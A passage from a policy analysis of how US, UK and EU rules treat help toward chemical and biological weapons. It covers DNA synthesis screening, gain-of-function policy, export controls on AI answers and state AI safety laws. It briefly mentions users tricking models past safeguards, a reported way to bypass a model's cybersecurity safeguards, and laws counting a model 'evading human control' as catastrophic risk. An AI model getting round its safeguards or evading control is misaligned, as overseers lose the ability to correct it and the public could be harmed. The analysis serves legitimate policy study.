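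AI strengthens the case for screening by function. In a letter to the White House science office, US senator Jon Ossoff (2026) cited research in which AI models designed new protein sequences that imitate known dangerous ones. Screening against a list may miss a design that no longer resembles anything on it. But function is much harder to judge than resemblance, which software can measure by counting matching letters. A sequence's effect often remains unknown until somebody tests it, and may depend on the organism that carries it.

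The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, has tested suppliers' screening monthly since August 2025. Each test set contains 1,000 sequences, of which 200 should be flagged, 200 should not, and 600 are ungraded. The set includes sequences that should not be flagged because a supplier could catch every dangerous sequence by flagging everything.

### How short is too short to screen

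Under the 2024 framework, suppliers screened every stretch of 200 nucleotides within an order, and the drafters planned to shorten the stretch to 50 in October 2026. Three nucleotides encode one amino acid, the building block of proteins, so 200 nucleotides encode about 66 amino acids and 50 encode about 16. A typical bacterial protein has around 300. Screening at the shorter length covers orders of 50 to 199 nucleotides and can detect a small piece of a dangerous gene inside a longer, harmless sequence.

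Shorter stretches also produce more ambiguous matches, because they are more likely to occur in several organisms. Going far below 50 nucleotides would mean screening primers, the pieces of about 20 nucleotides that biologists constantly order to copy or detect DNA. Screening every primer would burden ordinary diagnostics and research, and the software could identify very little from such short pieces.

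| | Length | Whom it covers | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides, with a planned change to 50 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, through their choice of supplier | Replaced |
| November 2026 policy | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, through their choice of supplier | Issued, with full force from October 2027 |
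| Senate bill S. 3741 | Not set in the bill | All suppliers selling to people in the United States | Not enacted |

According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government first published screening advice in 2010 as a voluntary best practice. The 2024 framework added the funding condition under an order by President Biden, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. In May 2025 Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Ossoff wrote that it was unclear whether a replacement existed. It is therefore doubtful whether the 50-nucleotide rule planned for October 2026 ever had legal force.

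The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that campaigns for wider screening laws, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with NIST-verified software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, so much of the rule's scope depends on decisions the agency has yet to make.

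The policy also applies to *benchtop synthesizers*, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, collects reactions from American biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also approved but objected that the policy does not cover privately funded buyers and that a minimum length does not solve *split orders*, in which no single supplier sees enough of a sequence to recognise it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins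 noted that the policy leaves out machines already in laboratories and that biologists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it.

Gronvall's last objection applies to any screening rule, whatever its length threshold. Screening only catches people who need a supplier, so it does nothing about a person who already has the organism or about the later work of growing it.

### A bill for all suppliers, and support from AI companies

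Congress could close the gap for private buyers by passing the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January 2026. The bill defines a *covered provider* as anyone who makes and sells synthetic nucleic acids to people in the United States, or who makes and sells equipment for making them. The definition includes resellers and applies regardless of where the buyer's money comes from.

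Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to issue rules requiring these providers to screen orders and verify customers. It would also have to set up audits, including surprise tests with simulated suspicious orders. To address split orders, the bill would have providers submit information on possible sequences of concern to a shared system that protects customers' privacy. Penalties would run up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company.

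The bill does not define a sequence of concern or set a minimum length. The Commerce Department would draw up the list of these sequences, with a fast procedure for provisional additions, and review the rules at least every two years. This avoids fixing a number in statute that technology may make obsolete, but Congress would be voting on a duty to screen without knowing which short or shared sequences it covers. The bill protects some ordinary work, since clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks and institutions with a good record could get faster review.

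The bill would also give the White House 90 days to assess federal oversight of biological risks. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) welcomed this part most. They argue that the government has rarely evaluated its earlier biosecurity rules, and that some of those rules would not have prevented the incidents that prompted them.

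By mid-November, neither S. 3741 nor the related House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law. NTI was urging the sponsors to merge the two and aim for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped organise in June 2026. Executives of DNA synthesis companies and many biologists also signed it. The signatories called the evidence on AI's present effect on biological threats "genuinely mixed", and laboratory trials of AI help have not resolved the question. They argued that screening is justified whatever one's view of AI.

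Besides checks on each order, the signatories wanted suppliers to keep records even of sequences that would cause no concern individually, so that investigators could trace a threat afterwards. A filter must either allow or refuse an intermediate step, but record-keeping lets a supplier ship a harmless-looking fragment while recording who bought it.

Some signatories also have an interest in the outcome. The AI company leaders who signed the letter are asking for duties on DNA suppliers, not on their own companies. Large synthesis firms that already screen orders would gain from a law that made cheaper competitors screen too. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry support among the reasons for the policy's momentum, and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks. Neither interest makes the proposal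 wrong, and the scientists who signed have little stake in either.

In September 2026 OpenAI backed four California AI bills. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* describes one as requiring AI models to follow federal screening standards meant to guard against biological threats. This description does not make clear what a model would have to do, because the federal standards concern DNA orders. A model that designs sequences could run its output through the screening software that DNA suppliers use, but a chatbot that explains a laboratory technique produces no sequence to screen.

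### Research defined by its outcome

US policy on risky pathogen research applies to experiments based on what they would do to an organism, so it can cover a laboratory that orders no DNA. Cotton and Klobuchar's bill and the screening rules depend on someone placing an order.

Federal policy already considered outcomes in 2012, but it covered a project only if the work involved one of 15 listed agents and could produce one of seven kinds of effect. On 20 July 2026 the White House approved a policy on high-risk life sciences research that largely drops the first condition. The new policy replaces the 2024 rules on dual-use research, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Cobb's (2026) *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential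 consequences of the research.

The main category is *dangerous gain-of-function research*, which the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* summarises as work that enhances a biological agent's properties "in ways that make it more dangerous". The underlying executive order of May 2025 lists seven outcomes:

- making an agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
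- creating resistance to treatment or helping the agent escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to transmit or spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that has died out

Work falls under the order if it seeks or achieves one of these outcomes and could have significant consequences for society. No finished weapon needs to exist or be expected. The scientist's good intentions do not exempt the work, though they would have under a test based on purpose. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance" because its potential benefits do not outweigh its risks.

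The difficulty is that scientists do not know an experiment's result in advance. A team trying to weaken a virus for a vaccine might find that one variant spreads more easily. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that lead scientists must keep checking their own projects against the definition. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, supports the ban and praises the case-by-case oversight of work that only might produce a covered result, since no list could anticipate everything.

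Others consider the categories too loose. The American Society for Microbiology, in a statement quoted by CIDRAP, objected that the policy defines them broadly and that stopping the research they cover would impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar worries among infectious disease specialists. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria that expert and AI reviewers could use. If the categories are as unclear as the critics think, cautious universities will probably stop work that the government did not mean to ban.

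The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. It applies to federally supported research, while a working group considers what to do about private laboratories. It also covers a second category, research with certain foreign partners. According to Wain-Hobson, the policy excludes purely computational work unless one of those partners is involved or the work results in a biological agent that meets the definition. The White House has chosen to monitor AI-enabled biology without barring funds for it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

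### Restricting a narrow band of data

A proposal published in *Science* in February 2026 would intervene earlier, by restricting a narrow band of data about pathogens while leaving most biological data open. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) explain in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* why data that link a virus's genetics to traits such as transmissibility or the ability to evade immunity are a concern. An AI model can learn what viruses look like from a collection of genomes. Measurements of traits could also teach it which genetic changes affect those traits, which could make dangerous pathogens easier to create.

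The idea is aimed mostly at specialised biological models, whose status under EU law is disputed. It has the advantage of leaving textbooks and most genome databases alone. It also puts the burden on the few groups that produce the sensitive measurements, whereas a chatbot filter affects everyone who asks about biology.

Restricting these data could seriously hinder vaccine researchers, though. They need to know which mutations help a virus escape immunity to choose which strains a vaccine should cover, so the most sensitive data are also among the most useful for defence. A restriction would not remove data that journals have already published or bind laboratories in countries that declined to adopt it. Somebody would also have to decide which scientists get access, and researchers outside well-known institutions could easily be denied it.

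The proposal is also in tension with screening by function. S. 3741 would have NIST develop models that predict what a sequence does, to help keep the list of sequences of concern up to date. Such models need data linking sequences to their effects. If the restrictions kept those data from developers of screening software, suppliers would find it harder to recognise a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing on a list. Giving these developers controlled access would ease the conflict, but the amount of data restricted would still matter.

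### The biological versions of the four sample requests

If a user asks for help with an end product, such as growing a listed pathogen, the purpose test and the select agent rules can give different results. A vaccine developer who holds the pathogen without registration has a peaceful purpose but still commits a crime. An AI company following the select agent approach would therefore ask where the user works and whether the laboratory is registered.

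A listed gene sequence is less definite than a listed chemical. The lists under the 2024 framework named organisms and toxins, and software worked out which sequences belonged to them, so whether a sequence counted as listed could depend on the length compared and what else was in the database. Even a clear match led to a check on the customer. An AI filter that refused every such request would be stricter than the DNA supplier, which may ship the DNA itself to a researcher with a legitimate need for it.

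With an **unlisted intermediate or technique**, screening helps only if the user eventually orders DNA. The outcome test works better because it covers a request to make a virus resist a vaccine, even if neither the virus nor the method is on a list. It works less well when the user asks about one routine laboratory step without mentioning the goal, because the step may be identical in a banned experiment and a student project.

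**General textbook knowledge**, such as how viruses copy themselves, is outside the select agent, screening and research rules. The data proposal wouldn't cover it either, because a general explanation contains no new measurements of dangerous traits. A recent paper that reports such measurements is harder to classify, because scientists read it as literature but AI developers can also use its results as training data.

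## Laws on instructions and technical know-how

An AI model supplies information, not materials, so the closest legal precedents for restricting its help are rules on teaching and on transferring technology. In the United States, the main ones are a criminal law against teaching people to make weapons, and export controls. The criminal law depends on what the teacher intended or knew, while export controls depend mostly on what the information is and who receives it.

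### Teaching someone to make a weapon

Section 842(p) of the US federal criminal code, enacted in 1999, makes it a crime to teach or demonstrate the making or use of an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about making or using one. "Weapon of mass destruction" includes weapons that release toxic chemicals or involve a biological agent or toxin. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

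The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that teaching is a crime under this section only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. A lecturer who explains a reaction to a class commits no offence if a student later uses it to poison someone, unless the student had already told her about the plan. Someone who posts instructions publicly usually doesn't know what any particular reader plans to do, so prosecutors would have to prove that he intended the instructions to be used for such a crime.

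Help with one part of the process can be covered, because the section bans distributing information about manufacture or use "in whole or in part". The ban on teaching and demonstrating does not include those words, but teaching normally involves passing on information too, so the difference probably matters little.

It is less clear whether the offence covers advice on where to obtain ingredients, since its text mentions only making and using. The Congressional Research Service thought a court might include such advice. Even if a court did not, American prosecutors could probably charge the adviser with conspiracy or aiding and abetting, provided the adviser had the necessary intent or knowledge.

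That state of mind is hard to prove even when the speaker is human. In 2003, Rodney Coronado, an animal rights activist with an earlier arson conviction, explained at a public talk in San Diego how he had built a firebomb. Prosecutors charged him, but the jury could not agree on a verdict in 2007, and he later pleaded guilty.

With an AI model, a charge against the company would depend on what it intended or knew. A company that releases a general-purpose model does not normally intend it to help with an attack. Knowledge is a more plausible basis for a charge, because users sometimes state their plans in the chat. But a user might announce a plan to gas a railway station and get an answer without any employee reading the exchange, and a court would probably not treat the company as knowing about it. The case would be much stronger if a reviewer had read the conversation and left the account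 open.

### The British offence of holding useful information

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 takes almost the opposite approach, applying to the person who has the information, whoever supplied it. It is a crime to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, and since 2019 it has also been a crime to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

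Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant planned or supported terrorism. A defendant can offer a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research, which the prosecution must then disprove. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, limited the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation. Owning a train timetable is not an offence, even though it might help a bomber, because people use timetables for ordinary reasons.

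The British test would be easier to build into a filter, because it depends mainly on what a text contains. But the law relies on the excuse to protect researchers, who can give it to the police or a jury. Users have usually given no excuse when a filter refuses their request. Under the limit in *R v G*, even someone with violent plans could probably own a standard laboratory manual lawfully, although other terrorism offences could apply to the plans themselves.

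### Export controls on know-how

Governments designed export controls mainly for goods, but the controls also cover knowledge. They usually combine lists that define sensitive items by technical criteria with rules that cover unlisted items going to a forbidden use or user, according to *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026). In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations, and the State Department controls military items under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

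The Commerce list includes chemical weapons precursors and human and animal pathogens and toxins (Kansas State University, *Controlled Chemicals, Microorganisms, & Toxins*). Many of the entries come from the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their controls on chemical and biological items. The group had 43 members when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) eased some licence requirements for allies. The State Department's list includes biological agents modified to cause more casualties.

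Both sets of rules also control information about making the listed items. In the Commerce rules, this information is called *technology*, and the entries for it refer back to the lists of materials. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that when it added 24 precursors to its list, technology related to them also came under control. A separate entry, which Base's *ECCN 1E350* reproduces, covers technology for plants designed or intended to make listed precursors. The controls therefore cover at least one stage before the finished poison.

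### What "required" leaves out

The Commerce entries generally apply only to technology "required" to develop or produce a listed item. The regulations define this as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the features that put the item on the list, so the entries do not cover everything a producer needs to know.

The regulations give the example of an imaginary product that needs a licence only if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Methods A, B and C let a manufacturer reach 399 megahertz, and adding methods D and E lets it reach 400. Only D and E are "required", even though the manufacturer uses all five.

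By the same reasoning, knowing how to sterilise equipment is not required technology for a listed bacterium, even though production would fail without it. A growth method that works only for that bacterium probably would be. The comparison is imperfect because speed is a number, while a bacterium is either on the list or not, so officials have to judge which knowledge counts as required. The definition also allows different products to share required technology, so a method essential to a listed precursor is not exempt just because drug companies also use it.

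This limit makes sense for a licensing office, which could not process an application for every lesson in sterile technique. But when applied to AI, it leaves out many ordinary steps where small amounts of help could add up.

### Published information, forbidden uses and foreign colleagues

The Commerce rules do not cover published information, what universities teach in their regular courses, or the results of *fundamental research*, which is research that scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep confidential. Some AI bills similarly exclude public information. A company's confidential test results generally do not qualify for these exclusions, according to *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025).

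A catch-all clause covers unlisted items, including unpublished technology, if the exporter knows they will be used for chemical or biological weapons. CSET points out that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of such use, and that an exporter cannot avoid responsibility by deliberately not finding out. Another rule forbids Americans, wherever they are, from providing any service they know "may assist or benefit" the development or production of biological weapons.

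Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American who shares AI prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office. This is legally an export to Canada, although it may not need a licence.

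### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that answers from AI models can already be controlled exports. The regulations define technology by what the information is for, whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The exporter would probably be the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access. Civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning the government does not have to show intent, so a company could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

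The article draws on tests by the Law Reform Institute, where two of the Bloomfield article's three authors also work. With help from an ITAR expert, the institute asked models from four leading American developers direct questions about several categories of military equipment. Every model gave information that would probably need a licence in at least one category. The institute did not build anything to check the answers, so the tests don't show that the models gave working instructions. It also did not disclose the categories, so readers can't tell whether any of the answers concerned chemical or biological weapons.

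One objection is that models learn largely from public text, so their answers should count as published. Just Security accepts that many do, but argues that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and that a private reply to one user is not itself a publication. The argument about private replies is weak where the reply repeats a textbook, because that information is already public. The argument about combining facts is harder to dismiss, but it leaves open how much arranging and explaining it takes to turn public facts into new technology.

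In June 2026, the government tested a much broader theory when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models at the time. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*). The stated concern was a possible way to bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards, not chemistry or biology. The department later reversed the decision on Fable 5.

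The order treated access to the model as the export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that a considerable stretch, because users see only the model's replies, not its code or *weights* (the numbers it learned in training). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found no precedent for requiring a licence on these grounds for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. A customer sued on 23 June, but the reversal may mean no court decides the point.

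The two theories are easy to confuse. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that treating each answer as technology would avoid the problem with access, since the user plainly receives the answer. A rule based on that theory would depend on what the model wrote, so it could distinguish between a controlled production method and a cake recipe, which the June order could not do.

Applying such a rule in real time would be very difficult. Software would have to classify the information, check whether anyone had published it and know the user's nationality, which users can misstate. Smith and colleagues report that general AI assistants often misclassify products even when given the control lists, because they fail to track the layers of conditions and exceptions. Blocking everything that might be controlled would be simpler, but the lists cover so much of engineering and science that the assistants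 would be much less useful.

### The effect on safety testing

People who test models for dangerous abilities may need to share the information that these rules control. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this makes the rules counterproductive. Many leading biosecurity experts are not American, and a licence to share the information with them can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in weeks. A company might then delay its model, test with Americans only or risk breaking the law. Bloomfield and colleagues also worry that a researcher who gets a model to describe a weapon might seem to have assisted in designing one, although they think the law should not be read that way.

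OpenAI made a similar complaint to the White House in October 2025, after the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) asked which federal rules unnecessarily hinder AI. Replying for the company, Lehane (2025) requested a general authorisation for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or confirmation that companies do not need one.

The problem is probably narrower than Bloomfield and colleagues suggest. They acknowledge that certain biological technologies can go to Australia Group countries without a Commerce licence, and that both agencies can grant authorisations lasting several years. Their examples involve Canadian, British and EU experts, so some of the exchanges they describe may not need a Commerce licence. They don't name any test that a company dropped or delayed because of the rules. ITAR is the more serious obstacle, because its exemptions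 for close allies exclude information about controlled biological agents.

The rules may also encourage testing, because a company that could be liable if its public model gives controlled information to foreigners has a reason to find out beforehand what the model can do. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and want the agencies to preserve it while exempting approved testers who vet their staff and keep records. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* proposes liability protection for developers that submit their models to testing and address the risks it identifies.

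When the Just Security article appeared, neither export agency had issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs. Miller & Chevalier (2026), a law firm, reports that the Commerce bureau processed licences more slowly and engaged less with the public between the start of 2025 and mid-2026, though it had signalled more rule-making. Slower licensing strengthens the testers' complaint, especially where several foreign experts each need approval.

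### When instructions are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most speech about dangerous subjects, including accurate technical explanations. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A manual seldom meets that test, because its readers may not act on it for months, if at all.

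Courts have still refused to protect instructions that amount to helping with a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed. For the purposes of the case, the publisher conceded that it intended criminals to use the book. Without that concession, the families would have had a much harder case, because novelists and curious readers also bought the book.

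Intent matters because punishing everyone who writes dual-use instructions would suppress toxicologists' speech as well as poisoners'. But knowledge without intent is sometimes enough. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training a foreign terrorist organisation, even in peaceful methods, while knowing what kind of group it is.

Two doctrines limit how lawmakers can write such a ban. A law is *vague* if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives police and prosecutors so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. A ban on "dangerous chemistry" would probably fail for this reason. A law is *overbroad* if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to the speech it may legitimately punish. A ban on publishing the lethal dose of any chemical would be clear, but it would outlaw safety labels and medical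 textbooks.

Requiring intent helps with both problems. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a law against encouraging illegal immigration by reading it to cover only intentional solicitation or assistance. Section 842(p) explicitly requires intent, but it still took three Congresses to pass, partly because of free-speech concerns, according to the Congressional Research Service.

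Export controls on information are harder to defend, because they can require permission before anyone speaks and usually apply whether or not the speaker intends harm. The exclusion for published information reduces the conflict with free speech, but it doesn't settle how to treat new combinations of public facts. That question is older than AI. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so the higher courts never decided it.

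No court appears to have applied vagueness or overbreadth doctrine to a law on AI-generated weapons instructions, and the nearest cases concern other subjects. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive AI-made election content because it covered too much protected speech, including parody. In that case, though, a person had made the video at issue and was clearly the speaker. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, another federal judge declined at an early stage to hold that the chatbot's words were speech at all. If courts eventually agree with that judge, lawmakers will have much more freedom to restrict AI answers than books. Users could still argue for their own right to receive the information.

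### Applying the rules to the four sample requests

The table assumes that the answer is accurate and, for export controls, that a foreign national receives it.

| Request | Section 842(p), for whoever supplies the answer | UK section 58, for the user who keeps it | US export controls on technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| End product | Covered with guilty intent or knowledge | Probably covered, unless the user has a reasonable excuse | Covered if the item is listed and the information is required and unpublished |
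| Listed precursor or gene sequence | Covered as part of manufacture, with the same state of mind | Depends on whether the information has everyday uses | Covered on the same conditions |
| Unlisted intermediate or technique | Covered as part of manufacture, with the same state of mind | Probably not covered if it has everyday uses | Usually outside the lists, but the catch-all applies if the exporter knows of a weapons use |
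| Textbook knowledge | Possibly covered if someone supplies it to further an attack | Not covered | Excluded as published |

These laws differ most on the request about an unlisted technique. Section 842(p) can cover it because the offence doesn't depend on a list, but an AI company will rarely have the intent or knowledge that the section requires. Export controls can bind a company that meant no harm, but the word "required" in them excludes most general techniques. If the user mentions a weapon, the company has a reason to refuse under either law, provided that a person, or a system whose warnings the company acts on, notices the mention.

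The case for export control can be weaker for a listed gene sequence than for a listed precursor. Public databases already contain the genomes of many listed pathogens, so a model that outputs one is probably repeating published information. Unpublished advice on turning that sequence into a working organism could still need a licence.

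## AI laws and bills: what counts as assistance in creating a weapon

The rules on instructions and exports apply to anyone who passes on particular information. AI-specific laws mostly apply to the companies that train the most capable models, and cover the risk that a model as a whole will help someone cause a disaster. These laws include chemical and biological weapons in their definition of that risk, so the definition determines how early in the production process a company has to consider whether its model could help.

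### One American definition and its relatives

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, defined a category of powerful "dual-use" models and required the Commerce Department to make their developers report safety tests. A model could qualify by substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, even if its developer had added safeguards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

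California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's central term, *catastrophic risk*, means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading human control.

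New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments replaced that term with California's (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The weapons clause in the amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) matches California's word for word, as does the one in Illinois' SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

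Congress is considering the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The bill keeps California's harm threshold but changes the clause on weapons. The new clause covers a model that provides "assistance that is not publicly available" in "the development or release" of a CBRN or cyber weapon.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term *systemic risk*, which includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security that can spread at scale. An explanatory recital, which is not binding by itself, gives lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using CBRN weapons as an example. A code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts submitted to the European Commission in July 2025, provides the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it helps companies meet are binding.

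| | Stages named | Help that counts | Minimum harm | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Design, synthesis, acquisition or use | Substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts | No fixed number | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Creation or release | Expert-level | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | California's in force; the other two take effect in January 2027 |
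| FRONTIER Act | Development or release | Not publicly available | Same as the states | Pending in the House |
| EU code of practice | Design, development, acquisition, release, distribution or use | Significantly lowers barriers or increases the possible impact | No fixed number | Voluntary, in support of duties that began in August 2025 |

### How the wording covers earlier steps

None of the American definitions mentions precursors, but they do not need to, because they cover creating or developing a weapon. Making a precursor, purifying a compound or assembling a gene for a weapon is part of that process. The definitions therefore cover techniques as well as substances, while the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a precursor covers only substances.

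"Development" is probably a little broader than "creation", because it more naturally includes early research that has not yet produced anything. Neither word clearly covers helping someone steal or buy a finished weapon, which the 2023 order covered with the word "acquire". Helping the thief release the weapon would still count.

These laws and the FRONTIER Act don't define a chemical or biological weapon. A court could borrow the definition in the federal chemical weapons statute, which treats a precursor as a chemical weapon if someone intends it for a forbidden purpose. Helping a user make the precursor would then count as helping to create a weapon, even if the user went no further. But a court might not read the term so broadly, because in *Bond v. United States* the Supreme Court preferred the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to the literal one. The choice of definition matters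 less here than it did in *Bond*, where the injury was a burned thumb, far below the harm threshold in these laws. The EU code doesn't raise this question because it covers "weapons or materials".

"Expert-level" describes the help, not the person who receives it. The laws are mainly aimed at novices who get help that previously only a specialist could give. But a task that a novice could never manage alone may be routine for an expert, and none of the three state laws makes clear whether help with such a task is expert-level. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, omits the phrase, so a simple but unpublished tip could count under it but not under the state laws.

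To meet the causal test, the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but its contribution doesn't have to be decisive. In the earlier invented example of a ten-step plan, outside help with three steps made success nearly six times as likely, and a developer would struggle to call that immaterial. A single answer that saved an already capable chemist an afternoon would probably not qualify. The laws set no numerical threshold between these cases, so a company has to judge for itself how much help is material.

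The harm threshold excludes more than any other part of the definition. Help likely to lead to the poisoning of 20 people would not create a catastrophic risk unless the attack could also injure many more or cause enormous damage. Deaths from several small attacks cannot be combined to meet the threshold, because they must come from a single incident. The definition covers foreseeable risks, so it can apply before anyone has died, and a developer must consider such risks before releasing a model.

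### When the information is already public

All three state laws and the FRONTIER Act contain a *public-availability exclusion*. Under it, a model's answer does not add to catastrophic risk if the public can already get the information "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". The last five words stop companies from citing each other's chatbots as the public source.

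The exclusion for public information removes much of what "creation" and "development" would otherwise cover. Chemists have published ways to make many industrial chemicals, including some on the weapons schedules, and public databases contain the genomes of many dangerous organisms. If a model only repeats this material, the risk does not count, however close the step is to a finished weapon. The exclusion is easy to defend in these cases because people could still find the material in a library if a company blocked the answer.

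It is much less clear whether a model's answer counts as assistance when every step is public but the full sequence is not. Suppose ten papers, written decades apart for unrelated reasons, each describe one step of a process, but nobody has published which steps to combine or in what order. A model then gives a user the full sequence.

If "information" in the FRONTIER Act means each separate fact, everything in the answer is public and the exclusion applies. If it means the answer as a whole, it includes the selection and order of the facts, which no source contains in a substantially similar form. The wording slightly favours the second reading because it refers to the "form" of the information and to "a source". But federal law normally treats a singular noun as including the plural, so "a source" could mean ten sources.

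The purpose of these laws also favours judging the answer as a whole, since choosing and ordering the steps is hard for a novice. But if any new combination of sources counted as unpublished, the exclusion would protect very little, because nearly every long chatbot answer combines several sources.

American rules on government secrets offer a possible compromise. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it reveals an additional association or relationship that the individual facts do not. An AI law could similarly count a combination of facts as assistance only if it tells the user something new, such as which of several published methods work together, and not if it only saves reading time. Officials would still disagree about whether some combinations reveal anything new.

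It is also unclear how hard a source can be to find and still count as public. The vetoed California bill excluded information only if an ordinary person could reasonably get it. SB 53 has no such condition, so a thesis in a foreign university's online archive might count as public even if no novice would find it. This affects how companies can use experiments like OpenAI's GPT-4 study, which measure what people find with and without a model. A large difference between the groups could come entirely from public facts, and the developer might then argue that the law does not cover the resulting risk.

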